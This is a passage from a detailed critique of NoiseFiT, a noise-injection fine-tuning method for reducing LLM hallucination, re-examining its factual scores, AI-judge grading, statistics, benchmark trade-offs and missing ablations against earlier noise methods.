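| 3, highest SNR | not reported | 77.3 | 77.4 |
| 3, lowest SNR | not reported | 76.5 | 78.4 |
| 12, highest SNR | 75.6 | 75.8 | 75.2 |
| 12, lowest SNR | 77.0 | 74.4 | 76.4 |
| All 32 | 74.4 | 75.8 | 76.4 |

Noise in three layers did best, with an average of 77.4%, compared with 75.7% for 12 layers and 75.5% for all layers. Khadangi and colleagues conclude that three layers consistently beat broader noise, and at one point give 76.4% as the best 12-layer score. They overlook the NoiseFiT model *Mistral 7B v0.1 12 0.001 L*, which had noise in the 12 lowest-SNR layers at a base of 0.001 and scored 77.0%, higher than one of the three-layer settings. They give no factual scores for the Mistral models they trained with noise in six layers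 or with a base of 0.3 in three layers, so the test can't show how quickly performance falls between 3 and 12 layers.

Some of the totals don't match the category scores behind them. Weighting each category by its number of questions should reproduce the total, and it does to within 0.2 points for 32 of the 39 totals. Three of the four three-layer settings for Mistral are off by a point or more:

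| Mistral, three layers | Reported total | Total implied by the categories |
|---|---|---|
| Highest SNR, base 0.1 | 77.4 | 76.3 |
| Lowest SNR, base 0.1 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Highest SNR, base 0.01 | 77.3 | 76.3 |
| Lowest SNR, base 0.01 | 76.5 | 78.2 |

For example, the category averages in NoiseFiT's *Mistral 7B v0.1 0.01 L* give 78.2% overall, but the page reports 76.5%. If the category scores are right, only 2 of Mistral's 13 noisy settings beat plain fine-tuning, as do 14 of all 29 noisy settings. The highest-SNR layers would score higher in six of the nine three-layer pairs instead of seven. In both Mistral pairs, the lowest-SNR layers would score about two points higher, though Mistral's average would barely change.

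### Gains and losses by subject

Mistral's best noisy setting gave 815 correct answers, 12 more than plain fine-tuning. It also gave exactly 12 more correct answers about famous sports players, so its gains and losses in the other 16 categories cancel out. The table shows the nine categories in which plain fine-tuning or noise made the most notable difference:

| Category | Questions | Base model | Plain fine-tuning | Best noisy setting |
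|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous sports players | 15 | 48.0 | 74.7 | 90.7 |
| Scientific discoveries | 17 | 57.6 | 81.2 | 82.4 |
| Who invented something | 19 | 66.3 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| When someone invented something | 16 | 37.5 | 58.8 | 53.8 |
| Causes of diseases | 6 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Composers | 6 | 73.3 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| Animals | 17 | 63.5 | 34.1 | 38.8 |
| Subjects of paintings | 18 | 42.2 | 32.2 | 37.8 |
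| Literature | 19 | 81.1 | 75.8 | 78.9 |

Khadangi and colleagues highlight the rise from 93.3% to 100% on causes of diseases as a sign of better factual accuracy. That subject had six questions with five answers each, so the gain is 2 answers out of 30. For several other subjects, they quote whichever noisy setting scored best. The 88.2% they cite for scientific discoveries comes from adding noise only to the lowest-SNR layers, at a base of 0.01. With noise in all layers at the same base, Mistral scored 65.8% on the same questions, well below plain fine-tuning.

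Plain fine-tuning did lower some scores sharply, which is the kind of damage that noise might prevent. Mistral lost 29 points on animals, and noise recovered only about five of them. Results in the other models varied widely:

| Model and category | Base model | Plain fine-tuning | Best noisy setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, famous sports players | 74.6 | 30.6 | 29.4 |
| Llama 1B, scientific discoveries | 57.6 | 36.4 | 41.2 |
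| Llama 3B, subjects of paintings | 45.6 | 25.6 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 1B, when events began | 76.6 | 41.7 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 1B, who invented something | 65.2 | 45.3 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 0.5B, scientific discoveries | 28.2 | 11.8 | 13.0 |

Across all five models, the categories that got worse under plain fine-tuning lost the equivalent of about 65 questions, and the best noisy settings regained about 35 of these. Noise restored most of Gemma's losses but very little of Llama 1B's. Some recovery would be expected by chance, because the categories were chosen for one run's bad results, which were partly bad luck, and another run would tend to do better on them. Picking the best of several noisy settings would also tend to inflate the recovery.

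### What Grok counted as correct

Many of the questions about animals are riddles with one intended answer. *Mistral 7B v0.1 BaseFiT*, NoiseFiT's list of graded answers after plain fine-tuning, includes the question "Which animal is the gentle giant?" Grok accepted the manatee and rejected the elephant, while noting that elephants are gentle giants too. It rejected the hyena for "the fierce scavenger" because the intended answer was the Tasmanian devil. Grok also marked Beethoven wrong for "Who composed Symphony No. 9?" because the intended answer was Dvořák.

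For at least 26 of the plain model's rejected answers, Grok wrote in its notes that the answer fit the question or described it only as not the intended one. Those answers account for 2.5 points, twice the gain from Mistral's best noisy setting. Five of Mistral's six wrong answers on composers after plain fine-tuning were also of this kind, and all five named Beethoven. A change in the animals score is therefore little evidence of a change in hallucination, since answering with an elephant instead of a manatee is not fabrication.

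Grok was more lenient with landmarks. For Budapest, it accepted the parliament building in place of the intended Fisherman's Bastion, because the question was ambiguous. Its grading was also inconsistent. According to NoiseFiT's *Mistral 7B v0.1 0.1 H*, the model named the Great Wall of China four times as a landmark in Beijing, and Grok marked that answer right once and wrong three times. In NoiseFiT's *Mistral 7B v0.1 0.1 L*, Grok marked the same answer wrong all five times.

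Grok also accepted some wrong answers. For example, it accepted the claim that John Wheeler discovered black holes, on the grounds that he coined the term. These inconsistencies do not necessarily favour noisy training, but they add random error to differences of only a few answers. The listings also label each answer as noisy or plain fine-tuning. If Grok was given these labels while grading, they could have influenced its judgements.

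Grok also rejected at least nine of its own reference answers, including one that credits George Stephenson with inventing the locomotive in 1829 and one that credits Walt Disney with inventing animated films. If it rejected the training answers at the same rate, about 36 of the 832 would be faulty. Fine-tuning would then teach the models some falsehoods, which the noise would not correct.

Each answer scores either 1 or 0, so a model that replied "I don't know" would presumably get the same score as one that invented a name. The test therefore measures accuracy and would miss any improvement in a model's ability to recognise what it doesn't know. After plain fine-tuning, Mistral never declined to answer any of the 91 questions in the seven categories with complete published answers. Under AA-Omniscience's definition, a model that always attempts an answer has a hallucination rate of 100%,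 however accurate it is.

### Could chance explain the gains?

Five answers to the same question provide much less information than answers to five different questions. On those 91 questions, plain fine-tuned Mistral was right all five times on 64, wrong all five times on 20 and inconsistent on only 7. The effective sample is therefore closer to 208 than to 1,040. If the five answers to a question always received the same mark, the standard error of a score of 77% would be

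√(0.77 × 0.23 / 208) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

compared with 1.3 points if all 1,040 answers were independent. The pattern also leaves little for a consistency method to fix. Most of Mistral's errors were stable even under random sampling, and the model usually repeated the same wrong answer.

The difference between two models' scores can be more precise than either score, because both models answer the same questions. If they got opposite results on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, nearly twice Mistral's gain of 1.2. For Qwen, even if the models got opposite results on 20% of the questions, the standard error would be 3.1 points. Qwen's 7.8-point gain is 2.5 times as large, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain all of it.

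Khadangi and colleagues chose the best settings using the test scores themselves. Even if several settings are equally good, one will look best by chance. The highest of four equally good settings will typically score about one standard deviation above their average, and the highest of 13 about 1.7.

Mistral's three settings with a base of 0.001 give a rough estimate of the random variation between training runs. Unless the scaling factor α is large, their noise is so weak that they should behave almost like repeats of the same run. They scored 77.0%, 75.6% and 74.4%, a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With that much variation, the best of 13 equally good settings should score about 2.2 points above their average. Mistral's best setting scored 78.4%, which is 2.2 points above the average of 76.2%. Chance alone could therefore explain its lead, although an estimate from three runs is very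 imprecise.

Selecting the best noise setting explains less of the result for Qwen, since all four settings beat plain fine-tuning by at least 1.4 points. The comparison is still weak because Khadangi and colleagues report only one plain fine-tuning score per model. If that run happened to turn out badly, every noisy setting would look good beside it. Comparing the five answers wouldn't show this, because they all come from the same trained model. Testing it would require training models with both methods, using several random seeds for each, and choosing the noise setting on a separate set of questions.

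Khadangi and colleagues tested for significance by comparing each noisy model with its base model, so their tests don't address the comparison with plain fine-tuning either. They used the Epps–Singleton test, which checks whether two sets of scores have the same distribution. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found a significant difference in 28 of 29 cases. The exception, a Gemma setting, had a p-value of 0.105, although they describe all the results as significant in the text.

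Plain fine-tuning might well pass the same test, because it raised Mistral's score by 6.6 points. The test also responds to any change in the distribution, including a decline, and one of Gemma's noisy settings scored nearly seven points below the base model. A model could also produce a significant result by becoming more consistent without becoming more accurate, because more questions would get a score of zero or five out of five.

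Even a reliable gain would show less because the test questions resemble the training questions. Grok wrote both sets from the same kinds of templates, and some facts appear more than once. For example, the test set includes both "What year did Berlin Airlift occur?" and "When did Berlin Airlift begin?" The training set contains exactly 80% of the 1,040 questions, and the test set contains the rest. If Khadangi and colleagues split the questions at random, any near-duplicate of a test question has about an 80% chance of being in the training set.

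This overlap helps both plain and noisy fine-tuning, so it doesn't necessarily bias the comparison between them. But for the overlapping facts, the test measures how well training taught the model an answer, not whether the model avoids making things up about subjects it wasn't trained on. The overlap may also make NoiseFiT look better than it would on other facts, because training corrects the soft loss's targets only for facts in the training data.

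## Effects on other abilities

A model that invents fewer facts is less useful if it also gets worse at reasoning or at following instructions. To check for such costs, Khadangi and colleagues ran their fine-tuned models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the AI company Hugging Face. They report raw percentages, which mean little without the score that a model would get by guessing:

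| Benchmark | What it tests | Score from guessing | Plain fine-tuning, lowest and highest of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, usually with ten options | slightly above 10% | 11.9 to 30.0 |
| BBH (Big-Bench Hard) | Logic, arithmetic and language puzzles, with some world knowledge | about 29% | 31.9 to 44.3 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions with four options | 25% | 24.8 to 29.3 |
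| MATH | The hardest level of a set of high-school competition problems | about 0% | 0.07 to 4.7 |
| IFEval | Obeying explicit instructions, such as including a given keyword | not applicable | 8.7 to 37.5 |
| MUSR | Multistep reasoning about long texts, such as murder mysteries | about 34% | 32.2 to 38.8 |

The guessing scores for BBH and MUSR are averages over their tasks, which have between 2 and 19 options. MMLU-Pro's guessing score is slightly above 10% because about 17% of its questions have fewer than ten options, according to ekurtic's Hugging Face post *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*.

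None of the six benchmarks directly measures hallucination. MMLU-Pro and GPQA test knowledge, but the model picks from a list of answers, so it cannot make up an answer or decline to give one. IFEval checks the form of a response, not its content, so a response can get full marks even if its statements are false.

Khadangi and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the base models, so their results show how NoiseFiT compares with plain fine-tuning but not how much ability the models lose from fine-tuning overall. That loss can be large. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports a GPQA score of 4.9 for the chat version of Llama 3 70B, against 19.7 for the version without chat training, on a scale where guessing scores 0.

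### What the best factual settings gain and lose

Judging the trade-off requires a factual score and benchmark scores from the same trained model. Khadangi and colleagues report these in separate tables, and the examples in their discussion come mostly from the setting that gave each model its highest MMLU-Pro score. Llama 1B has a lower factual score in that setting than with plain fine-tuning, and Mistral has no published factual score for it.

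The table below instead uses the noise setting that gave each model its best factual score. It shows the change in score from plain fine-tuning, in percentage points. All five settings add noise to three layers.

| Model and setting | Factual score | MMLU-Pro | BBH | GPQA | MATH | IFEval | MUSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, highest SNR, base 0.1 | +1.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
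| Llama 3B, highest SNR, base 0.01 | +3.8 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| Gemma 1B, highest SNR, base 0.1 | +7.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −2.6 | −8.3 | −1.7 |
| Qwen 0.5B, highest SNR, base 0.1 | +7.8 | +0.9 | −0.4 | +1.2 | 0.0 | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| Mistral 7B, lowest SNR, base 0.1 | +1.2 | 0.0 | +1.5 | −1.2 | 0.0 | +2.0 | +1.1 |

IFEval scores fell in four of the five models, and the two models with the largest factual gains lost the most. The published scores convert to whole numbers of the benchmark's 541 prompts. Gemma passed 158 prompts instead of 203, Qwen passed 66 instead of 82, and Llama 3B passed one fewer. Mistral improved by 11 prompts.

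Hugging Face notes that IFEval favours models already trained to follow instructions, so Gemma's score on it could fall the furthest. Gemma's MATH score also fell, from 4.74% to 2.15%.

Only two of the six benchmarks, IFEval and MATH, require a model to write its own answer. The other four are multiple choice, so they may not reveal damage to the model's writing. This matters because hallucination is also a problem in what a model writes.

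Gemma's lower MATH scores don't necessarily mean that it became worse at mathematics, because answers also have to fit a specific output format. Hugging Face found that some chat fine-tuning seemed to lower MATH scores by making models too wordy. NoiseFiT's short training answers might instead teach the model to skip its working. Plain fine-tuning uses the same answers, though, so this would explain the lower scores only if the noise or the extra loss terms strengthened that habit. Khadangi and colleagues have released their evaluation files, which may help to settle this.

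Weaker noise avoided most of the damage. With a base of 0.01 in Gemma's highest-SNR layers, the factual score was still 5.6 points above plain fine-tuning, while IFEval rose by 1.9 points and MATH by 0.3. Raising the base from 0.01 to 0.1 added 1.4 points to the factual score but lowered IFEval by 10.2. The tradeoff was milder for Qwen, which at 0.01 kept 4.2 points of its 7.8-point factual gain and lost only 0.6 on IFEval.

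### Why most of the changes carry little weight

Many of the scores are so close to random guessing that small changes in them mean very little. On MUSR, only Mistral clearly beats guessing, and Llama 1B remains slightly below the guessing level even after gaining 1.3 points. Llama 1B is also at or near the guessing level on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Scores this low can hardly fall further, so a stable score is poor evidence that noise did no harm.

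Hugging Face's leaderboard corrects for this by rescaling scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100. On that scale, adding noise lowers Mistral's GPQA score from 5.7 to 4.1, and Llama 1B's is slightly below zero with or without noise.

MATH scores near zero have the same problem. Khadangi and colleagues cite a rise from 0.05% to 0.17% in Llama 1B as a sign that carefully calibrated noise can strengthen some kinds of reasoning, but the 0.05% model was also trained with noise, in its lowest-SNR layers. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.07%. The benchmark has 1,324 problems at this level, so plain fine-tuning solved about one and the 0.17% model solved two or three.

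Other reported gains are nearly as small. Llama 3B's MMLU-Pro score rose from 25.81% to 25.85%, or about five questions out of 12,032. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing evaluations, a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within sampling noise. Only four of the 30 benchmark changes in the trade-off table exceed two points, and three of those are on IFEval.

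Gemma's loss on IFEval is too large to blame on the choice of questions. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.375 × 0.625 / 541 + 0.292 × 0.708 / 541) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

and the loss is 2.9 times that. For Qwen, the same calculation gives a standard error of 2.1 points and a loss only 1.4 times as large.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question to measure the difference between them more precisely. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, in controlled experiments, pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected. Khadangi and colleagues give neither error bars nor paired comparisons for the benchmarks.

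Neither method accounts for variation between training runs, and each score here comes from a single run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes LoRA runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the correction and the order of the training data. Their scores on a 1,000-question test varied roughly twice as much as the choice of questions would explain. If Gemma's runs varied that much, a gap of 8.3 points would appear by chance about one time in seven. Gemma's losses on MATH and MMLU-Pro don't rule out chance, since one bad run could lower all three scores.

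If Mistral's four runs with a base of 0.001 are again treated as near-repeats, its scores appear to vary less from run to run. Their standard deviation was 0.4 points on MMLU-Pro, 0.6 on BBH, 0.8 on GPQA, 1.2 on IFEval and 1.1 on MUSR. The difference between two single runs should have a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large. By this rough yardstick, none of Mistral's changes in the trade-off table stands out from run-to-run variation, though the 1.5-point gain on BBH comes closest.

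As with the factual scores, picking the best of many settings inflates the results. Khadangi and colleagues trained 20 noisy versions of Mistral and highlighted the top MUSR score, 41.49%, which is 1.8 points above the average of the 20. If all the settings were equally good and their scores varied as much as those of the four weak-noise runs, the best score would typically be about 2.1 points above average.

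Counting every result avoids this selection. Across 36 noisy settings and six benchmarks, NoiseFiT beat plain fine-tuning in 104 of 216 comparisons, lost in 109 and tied in 3. It won more often with Mistral (68 of 120 comparisons) than with the four smaller models (36 of 96). With Mistral, it won 17 of 20 comparisons on IFEval, but all 20 use the same plain fine-tuning run. An ordinary fluctuation that lowered that run's score by 1.2 points would account for Mistral's whole average gain on IFEval.

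### No noise scale is best for everything

Khadangi and colleagues recommend a base noise scale of 0.01 or 0.1 and warn that 0.3 can make performance unstable. They tested 0.3 only on Mistral, with noise in three layers. Within each group of averages below, the choices of layers stay the same and only the noise scale changes. The first group averages runs with noise in either the 3 highest-SNR layers or the 3 lowest. The second averages runs with noise in the 6 lowest-SNR layers, the 12 highest, the 12 lowest or all 32.

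| Layers with noise | Base | MMLU-Pro | BBH | GPQA | MATH | IFEval | MUSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | none | 30.0 | 44.3 | 29.3 | 3.0 | 11.5 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 30.0 | 45.5 | 25.6 | 3.0 | 12.3 | 39.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 29.9 | 45.2 | 28.2 | 3.1 | 11.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 29.5 | 44.6 | 30.1 | 3.0 | 11.6 | 39.4 |
| 6 to 32 | 0.001 | 29.6 | 44.9 | 29.1 | 2.2 | 13.1 | 39.7 |
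| 6 to 32 | 0.01 | 30.0 | 44.5 | 29.1 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 40.1 |
| 6 to 32 | 0.1 | 29.7 | 44.3 | 29.4 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 40.2 |

The strongest noise, with a base scale of 0.3, did no visible harm to Mistral. Both models trained with it scored within 1.3 points of plain fine-tuning on every benchmark. Gemma's scores fell at 0.1, so a scale that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

Stronger noise goes with lower BBH scores and higher GPQA scores in both groups. Plain fine-tuning doesn't fit a trade-off between reasoning and knowledge, though. If noise lowered BBH scores, training without noise should give the highest score, but it gives one of the lowest. The GPQA results are also odd, because adding weak noise to three layers lowered the score by 3.7 points, while adding strong noise to three layers raised it by 0.8.

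MATH has a similar anomaly. A base noise scale of 0.001 should give results close to plain fine-tuning, but all four runs at that scale scored lower than plain fine-tuning, by 0.8 points on average. Random variation between runs or the soft loss could explain this. The soft loss changes training even without noise if its temperature isn't 1.

### Keeping ability, with tuning for each task

Khadangi and colleagues conclude that NoiseFiT makes models more reliable "without sacrificing capability", but that it needs careful tuning for each task. The multiple-choice results mostly support the claim about capability, at least for scores that were high enough to fall. When each model's scores are averaged over all its noisy settings, 18 of the 20 averages (five models on four benchmarks) are within one point of plain fine-tuning. The other two are gains of 1.7 points for Llama 3B on GPQA and 1.1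 points for Qwen on MMLU-Pro. Qwen's gain is more convincing because MMLU-Pro has many more questions and all four noisy settings beat plain fine-tuning by at least 0.9 points.

The claim is weakest for instruction following. The average IFEval score fell by 1.4 points in Llama 1B, 0.2 in Llama 3B, 1.7 in Qwen and 2.2 in Gemma, and rose by 1.2 in Mistral. For anyone who wants to use Gemma as an assistant, losing nearly a quarter of the prompts it could handle would be a large loss in exchange for a seven-point gain on a short factual quiz.

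Tuning for each task also raises a practical problem, because a general-purpose model has to do all the tasks with one set of weights. In Mistral, every benchmark has a different best setting:

| Benchmark | Best noisy setting | Change from plain fine-tuning | Factual score of that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 6 highest-SNR layers, base 0.1 | +0.3 | not reported |
| BBH | 3 lowest-SNR layers, base 0.1 | +1.5 | 78.4 |
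| GPQA | 3 lowest-SNR layers, base 0.3 | +1.3 | not reported |
| MATH | 6 lowest-SNR layers, base 0.01 | +0.5 | not reported |
| IFEval | 12 lowest-SNR layers, base 0.001 | +3.0 | 77.0 |
| MUSR | 12 lowest-SNR layers, base 0.1 | +2.7 | 76.4 |

Fine-tuning without noise had a factual score of 77.2%, slightly higher than the settings with the best IFEval and MUSR scores. In their discussion, Khadangi and colleagues attribute the best MUSR score to the three-layer setting, which also had the best factual score, but their results table lists it under 12 layers. The three-layer model scored 39.89% on MUSR, 1.6 points lower.

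The comparisons above suggest that most of the differences between settings are random. If so, tuning would mainly select runs that scored well by chance, and retraining with the chosen setting would produce smaller gains.

The supplementary page *NoiseFiT* describes later tests on eight public benchmarks and summarises them as "One consistent direction of travel." Its average improvement covers only the five best noisy settings, which favours NoiseFiT. In the earlier Mistral results, for example, the 20 noisy settings averaged 0.5 points below plain fine-tuning on GPQA, but the five best scored 0.7 points above it. The page also gives relative improvements, which exaggerate changes in scores near zero. By this measure, Llama 1B's one or two extra correct answers on MATH would be an improvement of more than 140%.

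## Which part of the method does the work: ablations and other noise methods

Even a reliable gain over plain fine-tuning would not show that noise reduces hallucination, because Khadangi and colleagues added the soft loss and the consistency loss along with the noise. Separating the two changes would take all four combinations:

| | Cross-entropy only | Cross-entropy, soft loss and consistency loss |
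|---|---|---|
| Almost no noise | plain fine-tuning | missing for most models |
| Noise | missing | NoiseFiT |

### The missing controls

Training with noise and only the cross-entropy loss would show whether the extra losses are necessary. Theory predicts that they are not when the noise is weak and the soft-loss temperature is 1. Computing the cross-entropy loss with the noise applied gives the same main penalty at a lower strength, and raising the noise's standard deviation by 18% would make up the difference.

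The same losses with almost no noise would show what the losses do by themselves. At a temperature of 1, both extra losses would nearly vanish and leave plain fine-tuning. At a temperature of 2, the soft loss would still have an effect. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the trainer treats the softened predictions as a fixed target at each step. Cross-entropy and the soft loss have equal weights, so training settles where

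p = ½ · (1 + p_soft)

Here p is the probability of the correct answer, and p_soft is that probability after softening. The solution is p = 85%, whereas cross-entropy alone keeps pushing p towards 100%. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* proposes using softened targets from a teacher model on their own to reduce hallucination.

LoRA dropout could also keep the extra losses above zero, because it makes even two clean passes differ slightly. *R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) deliberately uses this effect by running each batch twice with different dropout and penalising any disagreement between the two sets of predictions. NoiseFiT with the noise switched off would be a weak version of R-Drop.

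The runs with a base noise standard deviation of 0.001 come close to this control. In Mistral, Khadangi and colleagues tested three choices of layers at every noise level. The average factual score across these choices was 75.7% at 0.001, 75.3% at 0.01 and 76.0% at 0.1, so a hundredfold increase in noise barely changed it. Gemma scored 51.0% at 0.001, 3.4 points above plain fine-tuning and about half the gain of its best setting. Raising the base to 0.01 in the same layers lowered the score to 43.8%. With one run per setting, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the noise itself explains little of the improvement.

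### The 2026 ablation

An anonymous 2026 submission with the same title as Khadangi and colleagues' paper tests the losses more directly. Its supplementary page, *NoiseFiT*, describes two experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned on Alpaca. One trains the model on separate parts of the loss. The other compares NoiseFiT with R-Drop and with NEFTune, which adds noise to the embeddings. The page shows the scores only in charts. The public version of Khadangi and colleagues' paper, last revised in May 2025, predates both experiments.

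Training on the consistency loss alone, or on the KL loss alone (presumably the soft loss), badly damaged the model. Scores fell on MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending for a passage), but rose on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The authors call the TruthfulQA scores misleadingly high and present both runs as cautionary controls.

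The collapse happens because both losses measure only whether two sets of predictions agree, and a model that makes the same predictions for every prompt achieves perfect agreement. Neither loss compares the predictions with a correct answer or with what the model had learned before.

The rise on TruthfulQA probably comes from how the benchmark is scored. The page uses the MC2 version, which lists true and false answers to each question and measures the share of the model's probability that goes to the true ones. On a question with three of each, a capable model that has learned the misconception might put 70% of its probability on the false answers and score 30%, while a model too damaged to prefer any answer would score 50%. On ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, where usually one option in four is right, the damaged model would score about 25%, far below a capable one. Forgetting can therefore raise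 the TruthfulQA score while lowering the others.

A higher TruthfulQA score is good evidence of improvement only if the other scores don't fall. The page plots training cost against TruthfulQA alone, so the plot doesn't show whether they did. It also ranks the methods by their average score, and if that average includes TruthfulQA, some damage to the model could raise a method's rank.

The paper concludes that each component of the loss matters. The collapse supports this only for cross-entropy, which was already expected to matter. Showing that the other two losses help would require adding each one separately to cross-entropy and comparing the result with cross-entropy alone at the same noise level.

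In the comparison with other methods, every NoiseFiT variant had a higher average score than NEFTune and R-Drop. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, had already tested Llama 2 on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA after training on Alpaca and other datasets, and found that their noise left the scores about the same. A method that beats NEFTune on such tests may therefore only have beaten plain fine-tuning.

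The page's headline gain of 7.7 points doesn't separate the effects of the components either, because it is measured against the base model, not plain fine-tuning.

### Earlier noise methods

Researchers were adding noise during fine-tuning well before NoiseFiT, mostly to prevent overfitting. *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced Layer-wise Noise Stability Regularization (LNSR) to make training on small datasets more stable. *HyPe* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) simplified the idea by dropping the extra penalty. *SymNoise* (Yadav and Singh, 2023) modified NEFTune. *Latent Paraphrasing* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LaPael, which uses learned noise to help a model absorb new documents.

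| Method | Where noise enters | Distribution and scale | Extra loss | Outcome measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNSR | first layer | Gaussian, fixed standard deviation | squared change in each later layer | four language-understanding tasks | average 77.16 → 78.85 |
| R-Drop | throughout the network | dropout at a fixed rate | two-way KL between two passes | translation and language understanding | average translation score 32.44 → 34.68 |
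| HyPe | input of every layer | Gaussian or uniform, fixed scale | none | the same four tasks as LNSR | average 79.15 → 80.75 |
| NEFTune | embeddings | uniform, smaller per token in longer texts | none | preference of an AI judge | 29.79% → 64.69% |
| SymNoise | embeddings | symmetric | none | preference of an AI judge | 29.79% → 69.04% |
| LaPael | early layers | learned, dependent on the text | none during fine-tuning | questions about new documents | better than plain fine-tuning and NEFTune |

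The four tasks are RTE (whether one text follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and STS-B (how similar two sentences are). The LNSR and HyPe results in the table are for BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters that classifies text instead of writing it. The translation score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

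### Does noise help without a penalty?

Hua and colleagues ran one of the controls that NoiseFiT lacks. LNSR adds Gaussian noise at the first layer, runs the model with and without it, and penalises the squared difference between the two hidden states at every later layer. For comparison, they also trained with the noise but without the penalty. Each figure is an average over 25 random seeds:

| Training | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | STS-B | Average |
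|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 70.13 | 87.57 | 61.56 | 89.38 | 77.16 |
| Noise only | 70.62 | 87.95 | 60.18 | 89.34 | 77.02 |
| Noise and penalty | 73.31 | 88.50 | 63.35 | 90.23 | 78.85 |

On average, noise alone had no effect, and the penalty produced the whole gain. On RTE, the standard error of the difference between two of these averages is about 0.5 points. The 3.2-point gain with the penalty is more than six times that standard error, so variation between random seeds can't explain it. The 0.5-point gain from noise alone could easily be due to chance.

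Hua and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using an explicit penalty. Noise alone introduces a curvature term that can be negative, while their penalty, LNSR, is made up of squared terms and so can't be. NoiseFiT's KL losses can't be negative either, but they compare only final predictions, while LNSR compares hidden states at every layer, so the result doesn't directly apply to NoiseFiT.

R-Drop's results agree with LNSR's. Its baseline models already use dropout, so the comparison tests adding a consistency penalty to the same type of noise. On eight language-understanding tasks, the average score rose from 82.85 to 84.06 for BERT-base and from 88.93 to 89.73 for RoBERTa-large, a later and stronger model of the same kind. R-Drop trains both dropout passes on the correct answer, while NoiseFiT trains only the clean pass on it. For translation, R-Drop gives the consistency penalty 2.5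 times the weight of the average cross-entropy. NoiseFiT gives its consistency loss a fifth of the weight of cross-entropy, though its soft loss and cross-entropy have equal weight.

In an apparent counterexample, Yuan and colleagues report that HyPe gains 1.60 points with no penalty, but part of that gain may come from removing dropout rather than adding noise. They turned off dropout on the hidden states when they added noise, while plain fine-tuning kept it at 10%. With dropout back on, HyPe's average fell from 80.75 to 79.92, which halves the gain. A run with neither noise nor dropout would show how much of the gain comes from removing dropout. The 80.75 also takes the better of two noise scales for each task. With the scale fixed at 0.00001, the average is 80.54.

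Their tests of combined methods come nearest to the four-way design that NoiseFiT needs. These are averages over the four tasks:

| Training | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning with dropout | 79.15 | 82.81 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.75 | 83.27 |
| Dropout and consistency penalty (R-Drop) | 80.60 | 84.47 |
| Gaussian noise and consistency penalty | 80.85 | 84.88 |

Adding the penalty to Gaussian noise raised the average by only 0.10 points for BERT but by 1.61 for RoBERTa. The RoBERTa gain is hard to attribute to the Gaussian noise, because the noise had a standard deviation of 0.00001 in the combined runs. Two noisy passes would therefore give almost identical predictions, and the penalty would be close to zero. Other possible explanations are that some dropout remained in the attention steps or that the combined method benefited from a longer search for good settings.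 Each figure is also an average over only three seeds, and RoBERTa's CoLA score in the combined runs had a standard deviation of 3.59 across them.

LNSR gained about as much over its own baseline as HyPe did over its baseline (1.7 points against 1.6). Yuan and colleagues also list LNSR's average of 78.85 below their own plain baseline, but that comparison isn't fair because they took the LNSR scores from earlier work with a weaker baseline and, on MRPC, a different metric.

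### Layers and scale

The best layers for adding noise differed between the earlier methods. Hua and colleagues found that LNSR helped wherever they added the noise, and usually most in the lower layers. With HyPe, the later layers did slightly better. The average was 79.54 with noise in the six layers nearest the input, 79.91 in the six nearest the output and 80.54 in all 24. The two results are compatible because LNSR penalizes every layer after the noise, so adding it earlier regularizes more of the model. Neither result supports a general rule that three layers are enough, which Khadangi and colleagues suggest for Mistral.

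Hua and colleagues also measured how noise travels through BERT. They added Gaussian noise with a relative perturbation of 5% at different layers and tracked its size through the later layers. The noise shrank quickly in the lower layers and changed erratically in the higher ones. Fine-tuned models with higher accuracy usually suppressed it better near the top. This gives some support for measuring a layer's sensitivity to noise, as NoiseFiT does, although the accuracy was measured on a paraphrase task, which doesn't test truthfulness.

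The results on noise scale are more consistent, and harder to reconcile with the theory. HyPe's average score was 80.54 with a standard deviation of 0.00001, 80.04 with 0.0001, 79.96 with 0.001 and 80.18 with 0.01. The curvature penalty should be a million times stronger at 0.01 than at 0.00001, yet the benefit was no larger. BERT rescales its hidden states to roughly unit size, so the weakest noise changes them by about 0.001%, which seems too small to regularize anything.

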